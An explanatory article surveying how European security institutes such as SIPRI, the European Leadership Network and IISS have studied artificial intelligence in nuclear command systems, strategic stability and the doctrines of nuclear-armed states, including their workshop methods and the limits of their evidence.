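# European security institutes on AI and nuclear risk: SIPRI, the European Leadership Network, IISS and others

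## The institutes, and the basic ideas of nuclear stability and command

Around 2018, several European think tanks that specialise in war, weapons and diplomacy began to publish studies of artificial intelligence (AI) in and around nuclear forces. They write mainly for governments, bring officials and outside experts together, and are funded by grants, contracts and donations. Much of the work on AI and nuclear weapons comes from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the European Leadership Network (ELN) and the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London.

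### SIPRI, the ELN and the IISS

In 1964 the Swedish prime minister, Tage Erlander, proposed the peace research institute that became SIPRI, to mark Sweden's 150 years without war. A royal commission under Alva Myrdal, a politician and disarmament negotiator, worked out the plan. By SIPRI's account, the commission wanted the institute to concentrate on armaments and their limitation, and to do applied research on "practical-political questions" in constant exchange with more theoretical work. The Swedish parliament established SIPRI on 1 July 1966 as an independent foundation. It is legally separate from the state, although according to SIPRI the government adopted its statutes and pays it a yearly grant.

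About 100 people work at SIPRI, which is best known for the SIPRI Yearbook and its databases on arms transfers and military spending. These are all compiled from open sources, so a SIPRI author writing about nuclear command systems has no inside knowledge of them. The programme that covers AI aims to make recommendations to policymakers and to support dialogue among experts from governments, companies and different regions, according to SIPRI's *Emerging military and security technologies*.

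The ELN is younger, founded in 2011, and is a membership network with a small expert staff in London and Berlin. Its founders were inspired by Barack Obama's 2009 speech in Prague calling for nuclear disarmament. The ELN's *About* page puts its membership at over 450 past, present and future European leaders. The ELN's *Our Network Structure* page divides them into several networks. The largest consists of former ministers, officers and diplomats, and another has more than 100 younger specialists of 27 nationalities, including Russians and Turks. The ELN is legally a charitable company, and the Charity Commission's *Governance European Leadership Network* entry dates its registration in England and Wales to June 2024.

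The European Leadership Network (ELN) publishes reports, commentaries and group statements, and holds private meetings. Its reports do not necessarily represent its members' views. Its 2023 study of AI in nuclear command, for instance, carries a notice that the opinions are the author's and do not necessarily reflect the position of the network or of all its members.

The IISS grew out of British worry about nuclear weapons in the 1950s. It was founded in 1958 as a result of a conference held in Brighton the year before. The historian Michael Howard, who took part, recalled in an interview printed in *A Historical Sensibility* that three loosely overlapping groups organised the conference. One was a study group at Chatham House, another London institute. The group's leading thinker was the Labour politician Denis Healey.

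IISS is a registered charity and a company limited by guarantee, so it has no shareholders and its trustees would each owe at most £1 if it failed. It is larger than the other two, with 163 employees in the year to September 2024 according to Open Charities' *The International Institute for Strategic Studies*. It has offices in Washington, Berlin, Singapore and Manama. Its main publication is *The Military Balance*, an annual assessment of the armed forces of more than 170 countries, and it publishes the journal *Survival* six times a year. Its audience includes officials, academics and paying corporate members.

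The IISS hosts meetings as much as it publishes. Its *Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2024) records 139 events in nine countries over the year. The 581 delegates at the 2024 Shangri-La Dialogue, the institute's annual defence summit in Singapore, included 32 government ministers and 25 chiefs of defence. The IISS also ran smaller meetings on nuclear deterrence and doctrine in Islamabad and New Delhi that year. These were "track 1.5" meetings, where officials meet outside experts; "track 2" meetings involve only outside experts.

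### Other institutes and the EU consortium

London has two older institutes in the field. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) dates from 1831, and its *Annual Report of the Trustees* (2025) still gives the institute's charitable purpose as the advancement of "Naval and Military Science and Literature". Chatham House, formally the Royal Institute of International Affairs, dates from 1920. Its *Report and financial statements for the year ending 31 March 2025* (2025) describes it as a charitable company incorporated by Royal Charter. The institute gave its name to the Chatham House Rule, under which people at a meeting may repeat what they heard but not say who said it. Many expert workshops use this rule, so their published summaries often attribute views to "participants".

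The French Institute of International Relations (IFRI) in Paris and the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies in the Netherlands both work on defence and foreign policy. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) is a non-governmental organisation. The Austrian foreign ministry initiated it in 2010, and it opened in February 2011. According to the VCDNP website, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in Monterey, California, runs the centre.

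Several of these institutes also work together under contract to the European Union. In 2010 the EU's member states decided to support a network of independent think tanks on weapons of mass destruction, with the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium at its core. Four institutes founded the consortium: SIPRI, the IISS, the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt and the Fondation pour la recherche stratégique, a Paris institute separate from IFRI. The VCDNP and the International Affairs Institute in Rome joined in 2018, according to SIPRI. A Council Decision of May 2025 entrusts the technical work to these six institutes, under the responsibility of the EU's High Representative for foreign affairs.

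According to Dall'Arche (2025), SIPRI handles the consortium's general management and policy papers, the IISS's Berlin office makes a podcast on arms control, and the wider network has more than 120 members. The ELN is one of them. The consortium also circulates work on AI, and its February 2026 newsletter opened with a SIPRI paper by Lora Saalman on AI in the nuclear postures of China, India and the United States.

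### Strategic stability and second strike

Nearly all of these institutes' studies examine whether AI would make nuclear war or a nuclear arms race more likely, and they frame the question in terms of strategic stability. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a SIPRI report, defines strategic stability as the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build up a nuclear force. The absence of the first incentive is called crisis stability, and the absence of the second is called arms race stability.

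Crisis instability means that states have a reason to fire first in a crisis, even if neither wants a war. This could happen if two hostile states kept all their missiles in fixed silos and each believed the other could destroy them in a surprise attack. South Asia provides a real example of arms race instability. Su and colleagues report that Pakistan has worked on missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at its own target, partly to get past Indian missile defences that incorporate AI.

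The usual remedy for crisis instability is a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Ballistic missile submarines are the standard example because they are hard to find and therefore hard to destroy. If both sides can retaliate, neither gains by striking first. But stability depends on what governments believe as well as on their weapons, since a government that comes to doubt its submarines will survive may act on that doubt whether or not an enemy can find them.

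AI matters here because much of it is good at finding things in large quantities of sensor data. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, which warned that AI, quantum computing and better sensors could expose US missile submarines and argued for adding missiles that move by road. They also cite Chinese scholars at Tsinghua University with a similar worry, that American technology will become able to track mobile launchers. Both worries are about future capabilities and are not evidence that anyone can do this now.

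A state that fears losing its second-strike capability can build more weapons or hide them better. It can also adopt a launch-on-warning posture, which means firing its missiles after sensors detect an incoming attack but before the enemy's warheads land. The missiles then escape destruction, but the leader has only minutes to decide and must rely on the warning being correct.

### Nuclear command, control and communications

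Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, comprises the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and passes on the decision. Countries define the term differently. According to Su and colleagues, the Chinese term refers mainly to software and applications for the technical systems of command, while the American definition covers the infrastructure for awareness, planning, decision making and directing forces. Two governments that promise to keep AI out of NC3 may therefore be promising different things.

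Discussion of AI in NC3 has centred on three functions: strategic warning, decision support and targeting.

Strategic warning means using satellites, radars and intelligence to detect an attack. Its classic failure happened in 1983, when the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko system falsely signalled that American intercontinental missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and told his superiors so. Software trained on more data might make fewer such mistakes and give leaders more time. It could also produce false alarms that are harder to recognise, since operators often cannot see how a machine-learning system arrived at its output. Warning systems can also miss a real attack, and Su and colleagues think the fear of a miss may push states to automate faster and more widely.

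Decision support means collecting and analysing information and presenting it to whoever must decide. An AI system might merge reports from many sensors into one picture for a president and list possible responses. Nuclear crises have been rare, so there is very little history on which to train such a system. People under pressure also tend to accept a machine's suggestion and take it for their own judgement, which is known as automation bias. A rule that a person must make the final decision does not remove this bias, and states disagree on what such a rule requires.

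Targeting means assigning weapons to targets and revising the assignments as the targets move, hence the term "adaptive targeting". An example is following a truck-mounted missile launcher from one hiding place to the next. Software that improves one state's targeting makes another state's second strike less secure, so targeting ties NC3 directly to strategic stability.

### The P5, and the states outside it

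Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, only five countries count as nuclear weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Diplomats call them the P5 because they are also the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council. The ELN report *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) covers these five countries.

A study confined to the P5 leaves out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which also have nuclear weapons. Of all nuclear-armed rivals, India and Pakistan may have the least time to decide how to respond to an attack. During their conflict in May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance at an air base close to Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said afterwards that his country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether one of them carried a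 nuclear warhead. That figure is one interested official's claim, but the short distance between the two countries is not in dispute. Su and colleagues infer that Pakistan now has a strong incentive to use more AI in its own response.

A nuclear umbrella state has no nuclear weapons of its own and relies on an ally's for its security. Japan is one, under American protection, and so are Germany and Poland as members of NATO. Sweden stayed out of military alliances for two centuries, during which it founded SIPRI. It applied to NATO after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and became an umbrella state when it joined on 7 March 2024. SIPRI therefore published its first studies of AI and nuclear risk while Sweden was non-aligned, and its October 2025 report after Sweden had come under the American umbrella.

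Most European states have no say over any nuclear launch, but AI in other countries' arsenals still concerns them because of their location and alliances. American nuclear weapons protect Germany, Poland and Sweden, so an error in American warning systems could draw them into a war in which American bases on their soil would be targets. Finland and Norway border Russia. Austria and Ireland belong to no nuclear alliance but are well within range of several arsenals. Su and colleagues note that the distance between the United States and Russia or China allows long reaction times, but these shrink once American bases in the High North and the Asia-Pacific are taken into account.

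States without nuclear weapons could also add to the danger by using conventional missiles, drones and cyber operations, which AI makes more capable, against an enemy's early-warning radars or command links. Su and colleagues find that nuclear-armed states have begun to write this threat into their doctrines. They also credit non-nuclear states with giving the most persistent warnings in diplomatic forums, for example in a 2025 working paper on emerging technologies and disarmament by the Stockholm Initiative, a group of such states.

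### What the different kinds of evidence can answer

The institutes' authors have used several methods, each suited to a different question. Some gathered experts at workshops and published their essays or a summary of the discussion. These publications show which dangers informed people in a given country took seriously at the time, but not how probable those dangers are. Other authors, including Saltini, read doctrine, official statements and military journals. This method shows what a state says about AI, but much less about what it has built, and it works badly where a state says little. Saalman's survey, as summarised in the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *E-newsletter of the European Network of Independent Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Think Tanks* (2026), found that China and India had released limited official information on their nuclear command systems, while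 the United States had released a great deal. A third group reasons step by step from an assumed technology to a nuclear crisis, which can establish that a path exists and which assumption it depends on.

Questions about the institutes themselves need other records. Biographies show where a researcher worked before and after writing a study. Annual accounts and the acknowledgements in reports show which government or foundation paid, and sometimes for what, but seldom whether the money affected the text. Comparing a study with later official texts can reveal matching wording, but finding out who took a phrase from whom usually takes dated drafts or the account of someone who was present.

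## Studies built on expert workshops

Between 2018 and 2020 SIPRI brought together experts from rival nuclear-armed states and from states without nuclear weapons to discuss how AI might affect nuclear stability. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, funded the project, which produced three books of essays and a final report. SIPRI had published a book on the subject, *Arms and Artificial Intelligence*, in 1987, but the topic attracted little wider interest until the late 2010s.

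Three SIPRI researchers each edited one volume of *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*: Boulanin (2019) on the Euro-Atlantic region, Saalman (2019) on East Asia and Topychkanov (2020) on South Asia. They then wrote the final report with two colleagues. The project concentrated on machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, and on autonomy, a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input.

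### How SIPRI ran the workshops

Each volume grew out of a two-day regional workshop. SIPRI also held a workshop in New York that crossed the regions.

| Volume | Workshop | Co-host | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro-Atlantic (May 2019) | Stockholm, 22–23 May 2018 | None named | 14 |
| East Asia (October 2019) | Beijing, 6–7 September 2018 | China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations | 13 |
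| South Asia (April 2020) | Colombo, 25–26 February 2019 | Pathfinder Foundation | 8 |

SIPRI wanted AI and nuclear specialists to learn about each other's fields, and people from different parts of the world to compare their views. It also asked participants to work out how AI might change relations between states in their region. Boulanin writes that this design was based on the hypothesis that the effects would differ by region.

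SIPRI looked for people with complementary backgrounds from eight countries, including Russia and the United States, for the Stockholm workshop, and added some from China, India, Israel and Pakistan. The Beijing workshop brought together political, military, technical and academic experts from China, Japan and South Korea, along with others from India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Neither Boulanin nor Saalman explains in their introductions how SIPRI chose individual participants or how much say the Chinese co-host had in the guest list.

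At both meetings, speakers gave panel presentations, and participants then split into smaller groups for two sessions on what could go wrong and how states might prevent it. In Beijing the groups did this by building scenarios. Some speakers later expanded their presentations into essays that took the discussion into account, and SIPRI colleagues commented on the drafts. Each volume came out about a year or more after its workshop.

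Saalman's closing chapter also includes anonymous remarks by workshop participants, which she attributes to "one Chinese expert" or "a Japanese expert". Readers can check the signed essays against their footnotes, but people who weren't at the workshop can't check these remarks or tell how many other participants agreed with them.

### The Euro-Atlantic volume

Boulanin's 14 contributors included two SIPRI researchers, three people from United Nations bodies, and staff of universities and policy institutes. None worked for a company that builds AI. They feared that armed forces would overlook the weaknesses of the software they already had. A machine-learning system may fail badly when a situation differs slightly from its training data, and an enemy may be able to fool it by tampering with what its sensors pick up. Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency added that machine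 learning needs many examples, while many important military problems offer very few. The contributors broadly agreed that policymakers should not worry about super-intelligent machines that resist human control.

Several contributors thought the main danger lay outside nuclear command. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that AI could speed up conventional war. A state that already doubted its second-strike capability might then adopt launch on warning, or even strike first in a crisis, for fear of being too slow. Justin Bronk of RUSI argued that if armed drones could destroy the ground-based air defences that protect some nuclear-armed states' most important sites, a state with no good conventional reply would come under pressure to use nuclear weapons.

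The two essays on national forces gave very different pictures. Page Stoutland of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation, wrote that Americans commonly agree that a human must decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, with machine learning only in a supporting role. Topychkanov wrote that Russia decided in 2011 to reactivate the automated retaliation system that the Soviet Union had built during the Cold War. Boulanin suggested that the two governments may think differently about machines in nuclear decisions. But Stoutland wrote about machine learning and Topychkanov mainly about autonomy, so the essays are not directly comparable.

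### Avin and Amadae on the systems around nuclear command

*Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons* (Avin and Amadae 2019), a chapter of the same volume, covers the systems around nuclear weapons and their command systems, such as satellites that relay images, simulators on which planners test strategies, and the networks that bring news to officials. Most earlier writers on AI and nuclear risk had looked at the weapons and command systems themselves.

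They argue that nuclear deterrence requires computer systems that always allow authorised people to detect an attack and launch a response, and never allow unauthorised people to launch. Engineers protect such systems partly by limiting the points where an attacker can reach them, for example by cutting them off from every network. Autonomous software makes this harder because it needs many inputs and connections.

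Machine learning adds another weakness because developers can inspect the learning procedure but cannot inspect the learned behaviour as closely as they could written rules. By 2019, researchers had also shown that an attacker can craft an input that reliably makes a trained system give the wrong answer, and no one had a robust defence.

Military organisations know that their core command systems are targets and guard them accordingly. Avin and Amadae therefore expected autonomy and machine learning to enter the outlying systems first, where security is weaker. Many of these systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An attacker might disable a satellite believing this was a conventional move, while the victim saw it as an attack on its nuclear deterrent.

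Avin and Amadae also described how a state could use machine learning to attack a rival that has none. In one scenario, country A sifts procurement and logistics records to learn what equipment country B has installed, then searches the software for flaws. It attacks through hijacked computers in a third country, which disguise their messages as normal traffic. In the other scenario, country A tries to weaken support for country B's nuclear forces by sending different messages to different people. Cautious people receive histories of nuclear accidents, supporters of small government learn what the arsenal costs, and possible recruits see advertisements for other jobs.

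Spies and propagandists did such things during the Cold War. Avin and Amadae claimed that machine learning makes them cheaper, larger in scale and harder to trace. They did not estimate by how much, because that would require classified information, and they conceded that it is hard to show how a compromised outlying system could lead to an unauthorised launch. The chapter makes a good case that these weak points exist, but it gives no reason to think that anyone could set off a nuclear weapon through them.

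### The East Asian volume

Saalman's contributors described AI as a possible equaliser, because states with few nuclear weapons and poor early-warning systems could use it to detect an attack sooner and respond faster. The same states feared that AI would help a stronger power even more, perhaps enough to tempt it into a disarming first strike.

China's deterrent relies on American uncertainty about whether a first strike would destroy all of China's missiles. Li Xiang, an engineer at the China Shipbuilding Information Center, argued that AI could remove that uncertainty by helping the United States learn the routes, launch sites and deployment rules of China's mobile missiles.

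Chinese and Russian concern centred on the "false negative", the failure to notice a real attack. Euro-Atlantic authors worried more about unreliable software. The difference matters because a government that distrusts the software has a reason to keep it away from nuclear decisions. Some East Asian experts, by contrast, thought that a machine working from objective criteria would avoid human error.

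One Chinese participant in Beijing worried that China might suffer several attacks in succession before it could retaliate, and said that it would then have to take countermeasures in advance. The participant added that China's official no-first-use policy had not changed. Saalman concluded from such remarks and from Chinese technical publications that China was taking a more offensive stance, including on launch on warning, though she noted that this shift was still under debate and often denied. Her evidence shows what Chinese researchers were interested in, which may differ from what the government had decided.

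The participants also used basic terms differently. Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, wanted strategic stability to cover conventional forces, technology and behaviour in a crisis as well as nuclear arsenals. Another Chinese expert called the automation of nuclear response a "fact, rather than a guess", arguing that Russia and the United States had gone beyond considering launch on warning. Stoutland is unlikely to have accepted this description of the United States. A president can launch on warning without handing the decision to a machine, so some of the disagreement was about what counts as automation.

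The group also disagreed about arms control. Some thought the world had a brief chance to agree on limits while machine learning was still immature. Others replied that no one could define what to limit, and that the existing forums had too many old disputes to settle. Chinese participants proposed the BRICS group or the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation as places to talk, but American participants doubted that either could get beyond bloc politics.

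### The South Asian volume

Topychkanov's contributors came from India, the Netherlands, Pakistan, Russia and Sri Lanka. They found that India and Pakistan were trying to catch up in military AI. India's progress was modest and Pakistan's was harder to see, partly because defence research in both countries was underfunded and inefficient.

The contributors did not think AI could cause a nuclear war in the region in the foreseeable future, since neither country had many military uses for it. But most thought AI in nuclear forces could affect stability later, and wanted governments to act early. Some favoured a binding international treaty limiting military AI. Others thought confidence-building measures were more realistic, beginning with a regional dialogue on nuclear doctrines.

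Topychkanov also reports that many Indian scholars object to the term "South Asia" in discussions of nuclear weapons because it leaves out China, which India regards as its greatest nuclear threat. SIPRI covered China and India in separate volumes. This division suited Pakistan, whose nuclear doctrine is directed at India, much better than it suited India.

### The final report

*Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020) combines conclusions from the workshops with a survey of public information on eight nuclear-armed states. It leaves out Israel, which neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons. It covers what AI could do for nuclear forces, how far states were investing in it, how it might affect stability in each region, and how states could reduce the risk.

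They argued that states would run a serious risk by adopting AI too early. Immature systems could fail, or people could misuse them, and either could turn a crisis into a nuclear war. Such escalation can be accidental, caused by a technical fault or an unauthorised act. It can also be inadvertent, when a government decides to fight a conventional war and unintentionally ends up in a nuclear one.

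Boulanin and colleagues also argued that competition in military AI can do harm before anyone has built a nuclear application. A government may see a rival's investment, even in non-nuclear AI, as a future threat to its second-strike capability, and respond by raising the alert level of its weapons or automating part of its launch procedure. They pointed out that states already react similarly to missile defence programmes. This comparison is the best support for the argument, because it does not depend on guesses about what AI will be able to do.

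AI could also improve stability if it helped a weaker state protect its forces, because both sides would again be vulnerable to retaliation. The team thought it was too early to determine the net effect. They expected nuclear-armed states to adopt AI slowly and steadily, and found it hard to imagine that AI alone would trigger the use of nuclear weapons. Political tension and poor communication would matter at least as much. They suggested measures ranging from raising awareness to agreeing on limits for AI in nuclear forces.

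The title of SIPRI's press release for the report, *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*, is firmer than these findings justify. In the release, Boulanin said that answers to when, how and by whom AI would be brought into nuclear forces "can only be speculative", because the nuclear-armed states had not been transparent. The report's survey of the eight states established that they all treated military AI as a priority, but it was also limited by how little detailed official information there was on the place of AI in their nuclear plans.

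### What language models have overtaken

The American AI company OpenAI described its language model GPT-3 at the end of May 2020, just before SIPRI released the final report. Several of the project's technical assumptions now look out of date because a single large language model, trained on enormous amounts of text, can translate, summarise documents, write software and answer questions.

Boulanin and colleagues restricted their report to "narrow" AI, meaning programs that work reliably only on the task they were designed for. They contrasted it with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed a person's ability to understand the world. They wrote that even the most optimistic researchers expected AGI to remain science fiction for the foreseeable future. They cited an article about the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted a technological "singularity" by 2045, so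 the claim was doubtful even then. Researchers still disagree about AGI, but a language model does not fit the report's description of narrow AI.

Hagström's point about scarce data also needs revision. A language model can discuss a nuclear crisis without special training examples because it has learned from what people have written about crises. There are still almost no real cases to check its advice against, but this lack of data is now harder to notice. A Japanese expert in Beijing said that machine learning mostly helped armed forces observe events, and did much less to help them interpret events or decide what to do. A system that drafts assessments and lists options now contributes to those later steps.

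Avin and Amadae's scenarios have held up better. Their country A needed separate tools to sift records, search code and test messages on different audiences, and a language model can help with all three. Their central claim, that machine learning would make such operations cheaper, is stronger now than in 2019. The weaknesses that the Euro-Atlantic authors described also remain. Engineers still cannot fully explain a large model's output, and attackers can still craft inputs that make it misbehave.

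### What an invited group can show

Contributors to the East Asian volume included a scholar from China's National University of Defense Technology, a lieutenant colonel in Japan's army and a Japanese foreign ministry official responsible for disarmament. They wrote in a personal capacity, and their essays are not statements of government policy. But governments publish little on this subject, so signed arguments by people this close to the military and diplomacy are useful.

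Boulanin thought it notable that the Euro-Atlantic authors reached the same broad conclusions whatever their nationality. But they had taken part in the same project and written to the same brief, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 14 independent judgements would be. The essays also drew on more than the Stockholm discussion. Avin and Amadae thank the participants in a separate workshop held at Cambridge four months later.

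SIPRI could not properly test its hypothesis about regions with this design. The three volumes differ, but SIPRI invited different people to each workshop, worked with different partners and held the meetings months apart. Another group of Chinese or American experts might have stressed other things. Regions plausibly differ, and the geography of South Asia alone gives good reason to believe it, but the comparison between volumes adds only a little support.

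Invited experts may also avoid the most important subjects. Topychkanov notes that researchers in India and Pakistan generally do not explore how their own country might come to use nuclear weapons or suffer a safety failure, because doing so could seem to expose its vulnerabilities. The number of South Asian contributors who describe such failures is therefore a poor guide to how likely they are. A workshop also cannot supply facts that no participant has or is free to share.

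### Firebreaks and the testing of safeguards

A later project, Firebreaks, moves from listing dangers to testing remedies. Its partners are the Arms Control Association, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network, and it is funded by the Carnegie Corporation, which also funded SIPRI's work. According to the network's project page, analysts have explored at length how AI could contribute to escalation, but their specific recommendations have been "tentative and scattershot". The partners consider keeping a human "in the loop" necessary, but they do not think it can prevent every kind of accident. They also note that military leaders are now calling for faster adoption of AI in nuclear and neighbouring computer systems. Boulanin and colleagues had expected adoption to be slow and steady, though these calls do not prove that anyone has adopted AI in such systems.

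The partners plan to first gather specialists in AI policy and nuclear operations to write a list of specific options for safeguards. They will then assess these for the United States, partly through tabletop exercises, in which participants play out an invented crisis. Finally, they will ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the same safeguards would work there. The ELN's main task is to find these experts through its European network.

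A tabletop exercise can expose a bad safeguard. If a rule requires officers to confirm an AI system's warning with a second source, and players skip this step because they have only a few minutes, the rule has failed in at least one plausible case. If players follow the rule, that is weaker evidence that it works, because they know the crisis is invented. An American participant at SIPRI's Beijing workshop complained that existing exercises follow a neat sequence of events, while in a real crisis many things happen at once and involve many parties. The Firebreaks partners would have to design exercises without such a neat sequence.

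The last stage will probably be the hardest. Outside experts on countries such as China and India face the same secrecy that limited SIPRI's survey. They can judge whether a safeguard seems compatible with what is known of a country's procedures, but they cannot test it on the actual procedures. The ELN page and the Arms Control Association's *Firebreaks* notice both describe the menu as something the partners will deliver, and neither reports a completed exercise or any results.

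## Studies of what nuclear-armed states say about AI

Workshop participants can stay silent on topics they don't want to discuss. Another way to learn how nuclear-armed states regard AI is to read what their governments, officers and scholars have published. The ELN released a study of this kind in November 2023, and SIPRI released two, in October 2025 and February 2026.

The researchers read nuclear doctrines, defence strategies, commanders' speeches and papers that governments had submitted to United Nations meetings. Where these lacked information, they used military journals, university research, company announcements and the press. These sources differ in how much they prove. A strategy paper may describe only an ambition, while a contract shows that someone is paying for the work and a flight test shows that a prototype exists. Even a successful test does not show whether any nuclear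 unit uses the system.

### The ELN's four bibliographies

Saltini found that most published work on AI in nuclear command dealt with the United States. To fill the gap, the ELN commissioned four bibliographies on Chinese, French, Russian and British thinking from non-governmental experts. Each covered a national debate about military AI and its relevance to nuclear decisions. Oleg Shakirov wrote the Russian bibliography, and Fei Su and Jingdong Yuan wrote the Chinese one. Saltini researched the United States herself from public documents.

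Country specialists can follow arguments that never appear in English, which matters most for China and Russia. But relying on their bibliographies also makes much of the ELN report second-hand, because Saltini chose from material they had already selected.

The ELN then held two workshops. At the first, the bibliographers presented their findings. The second included analysts, scholars, defence practitioners and people from private companies, with experts from all five states. They played two tabletop exercises in which they believed that an adversary had put AI into its NC3 or was using AI-enhanced tools. Many players preferred traditional systems to AI for both early warning and data analysis. Players trusted AI's advice more readily when it matched what they already thought, and younger players trusted it more than older ones. Saltini gives no figures for these findings, which are impressions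 from two games.

### Old automation and new AI

Saltini writes that the nuclear weapon states already have AI in their NC3 systems, by which she means mainly rule-based software, not machine learning. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union automated parts of missile targeting and guidance, the logistics of launch orders and the processing of radar data. They hoped quicker warning would give officials more time to think. But the systems were prone to false alarms, and both governments concluded that people had to check the data and take the final decision. They considered fuller automation only for use if an attack left the decision-makers physically unable to act. These examples are all American or Soviet, so they are only weak evidence that China, France and Britain have AI in their NC3 systems.

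Rule-based software works well when its designers can predict what it will encounter and badly when they cannot, but engineers can usually trace a wrong answer back to the rule that produced it. They cannot do this with deep learning, the kind of machine learning that passes data through many layers of artificial neurons.

Large language models are deep-learning systems trained to predict the next fragment of a text. Saltini considers them unfit, as they stood in 2023, for critical decisions because they can confidently assert false things and are open to cyberattack. In a warning system, a single false output might identify a natural phenomenon as an incoming missile. She adds that the danger depends on the software's task. A fault in a program that routes messages matters much less than a fault in one that advises a leader on retaliation.

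In official statements, a government that reports AI in its warning network may be describing decades-old software, while one that plans to use AI for decision support may have a language model in mind. States keep the type of algorithm secret, and the ELN's workshop participants complained that arms control specialists were themselves confused about what "AI" covers. Saltini noticed that the P5's debates about generative AI, which produces new text or images, did not mention nuclear weapons, but she drew no conclusion from this about whether governments planned to use it in NC3.

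### What the ELN found for the P5

Saltini found that all five states see value in AI for surveillance, early warning, decision support and secure communications. All five also reject fully automating the decision to use nuclear weapons. The evidence for this agreement is much stronger for some states than for others.

American officials wrote directly about nuclear uses of AI. They wanted to use it to give leaders more time to decide, send orders faster and find targets more easily, and they acknowledged a risk of accidental launch. The British government promised to keep nuclear weapons under human political control but otherwise did not connect AI with them. It wrote more about how adversaries might misuse AI.

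In official texts, France praised AI for training, logistics and data analysis but did not discuss its role in the nuclear force. Saltini attributes this to French officials' view that the technology was too immature for doctrine, and to a conservative tradition of debate about deterrence in which even raising the subject can look like a departure from settled policy. France worried mainly that other nuclear powers would rely too heavily on AI.

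Chinese official texts called for human control over weapons but did not specifically mention nuclear ones. Scholars, policy experts and some officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) shared an informal view that machines would not replace people in strategic decisions. Chinese analysts also thought AI was too immature to support nuclear decisions, and feared that it would leave leaders less time to decide or give them tampered data.

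Some Russian military analysts wanted AI throughout the command structure instead of in separate tasks. Others feared that even limited military use could undermine crisis stability. Russian writers saw the most immediate value in using AI to process radar information, where they thought a malfunction would do comparatively little harm.

Saltini presents her evidence in a grid of five functions: early warning, surveillance, decision support, targeting and communications. For each state, she separates official sources from expert ones. She lists official American and French sources for all five functions, official British and Chinese sources for three, and no official Russian sources.

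The French entries are puzzling because she also found that French officials do not discuss AI in the nuclear force. The entries probably record statements about military AI in general, which she applies to nuclear command. A ministry that wants AI to detect battlefield targets may well want it for nuclear targeting too, but that is a guess.

Nearly every entry in the grid describes possible uses of AI. The clearest exceptions come from Russian experts, who wrote that their country's armed forces already used AI to guard fixed and mobile objects, watch patrol routes, and support daily operations and combat management. Russia is also the only state for which the grid has no official source.

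Saltini also tries to predict what each state wants from AI based on its nuclear doctrine. China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, so it should want AI for early warning, rapid response and accurate retaliation. The other four keep the option of first use, so they should want it for early warning and rapid decisions. The two predictions hardly differ, which suggests that doctrine explains little about what a state wants from AI.

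### Nine states on risk and human control

Su and colleagues examined which risks each of the nine nuclear-armed states recognises and what each means by human control. They drew on official statements, policy documents and scholarly writing, and translated Chinese and Russian passages themselves.

The studies found more agreement among states about risk than about control. States with and without nuclear weapons worry that AI is unreliable and that an enemy could corrupt the data used to train it. The British defence ministry has written of "machine-speed escalation". A House of Lords committee warned in 2023 that AI could threaten second-strike forces and make an adversary more likely to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. In India, retired officers and academics raise such concerns, but official documents mostly avoid the subject.

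Su and colleagues at SIPRI note that nobody has yet directly associated AI with launch-on-warning efforts, although several states have explored it for early warning. The United States keeps the option of launching on warning and claims that China is moving the same way, citing China's new missile silos. Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of China's rocket force, said in 2020 that China could retaliate before an enemy's weapons arrived. Some analysts believe India is building a similar capability by storing missiles in sealed canisters with the warheads already attached.

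They also cite changes in nuclear doctrine. France acknowledged in 2017 that incidents in cyberspace or outer space could escalate past the nuclear threshold. In 2018 the United States reserved the right to consider a nuclear response to significant non-nuclear strategic attacks. North Korea's 2022 law allows pre-emptive nuclear use, even against a state without nuclear weapons. Russia revised its doctrine in November 2024 to cover aggression by a non-nuclear state backed by a nuclear-armed one. These changes concern conventional, cyber and other attacks in general, and the connection with AI is the researchers' own interpretation.

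Human control is harder to define because governments use several phrases for it. A system with a human "in the loop" cannot act until a person approves, while one with a human "on the loop" acts by itself as a person watches and can stop it. Su and colleagues found that no state had fully specified which actions in a nuclear decision must stay under human control.

The United States went furthest in its 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review*, in which the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch order to at least some of the work of warning and advice, though how much of that work counts as critical is unclear. Britain and France used similar language in a joint paper with the United States the same year.

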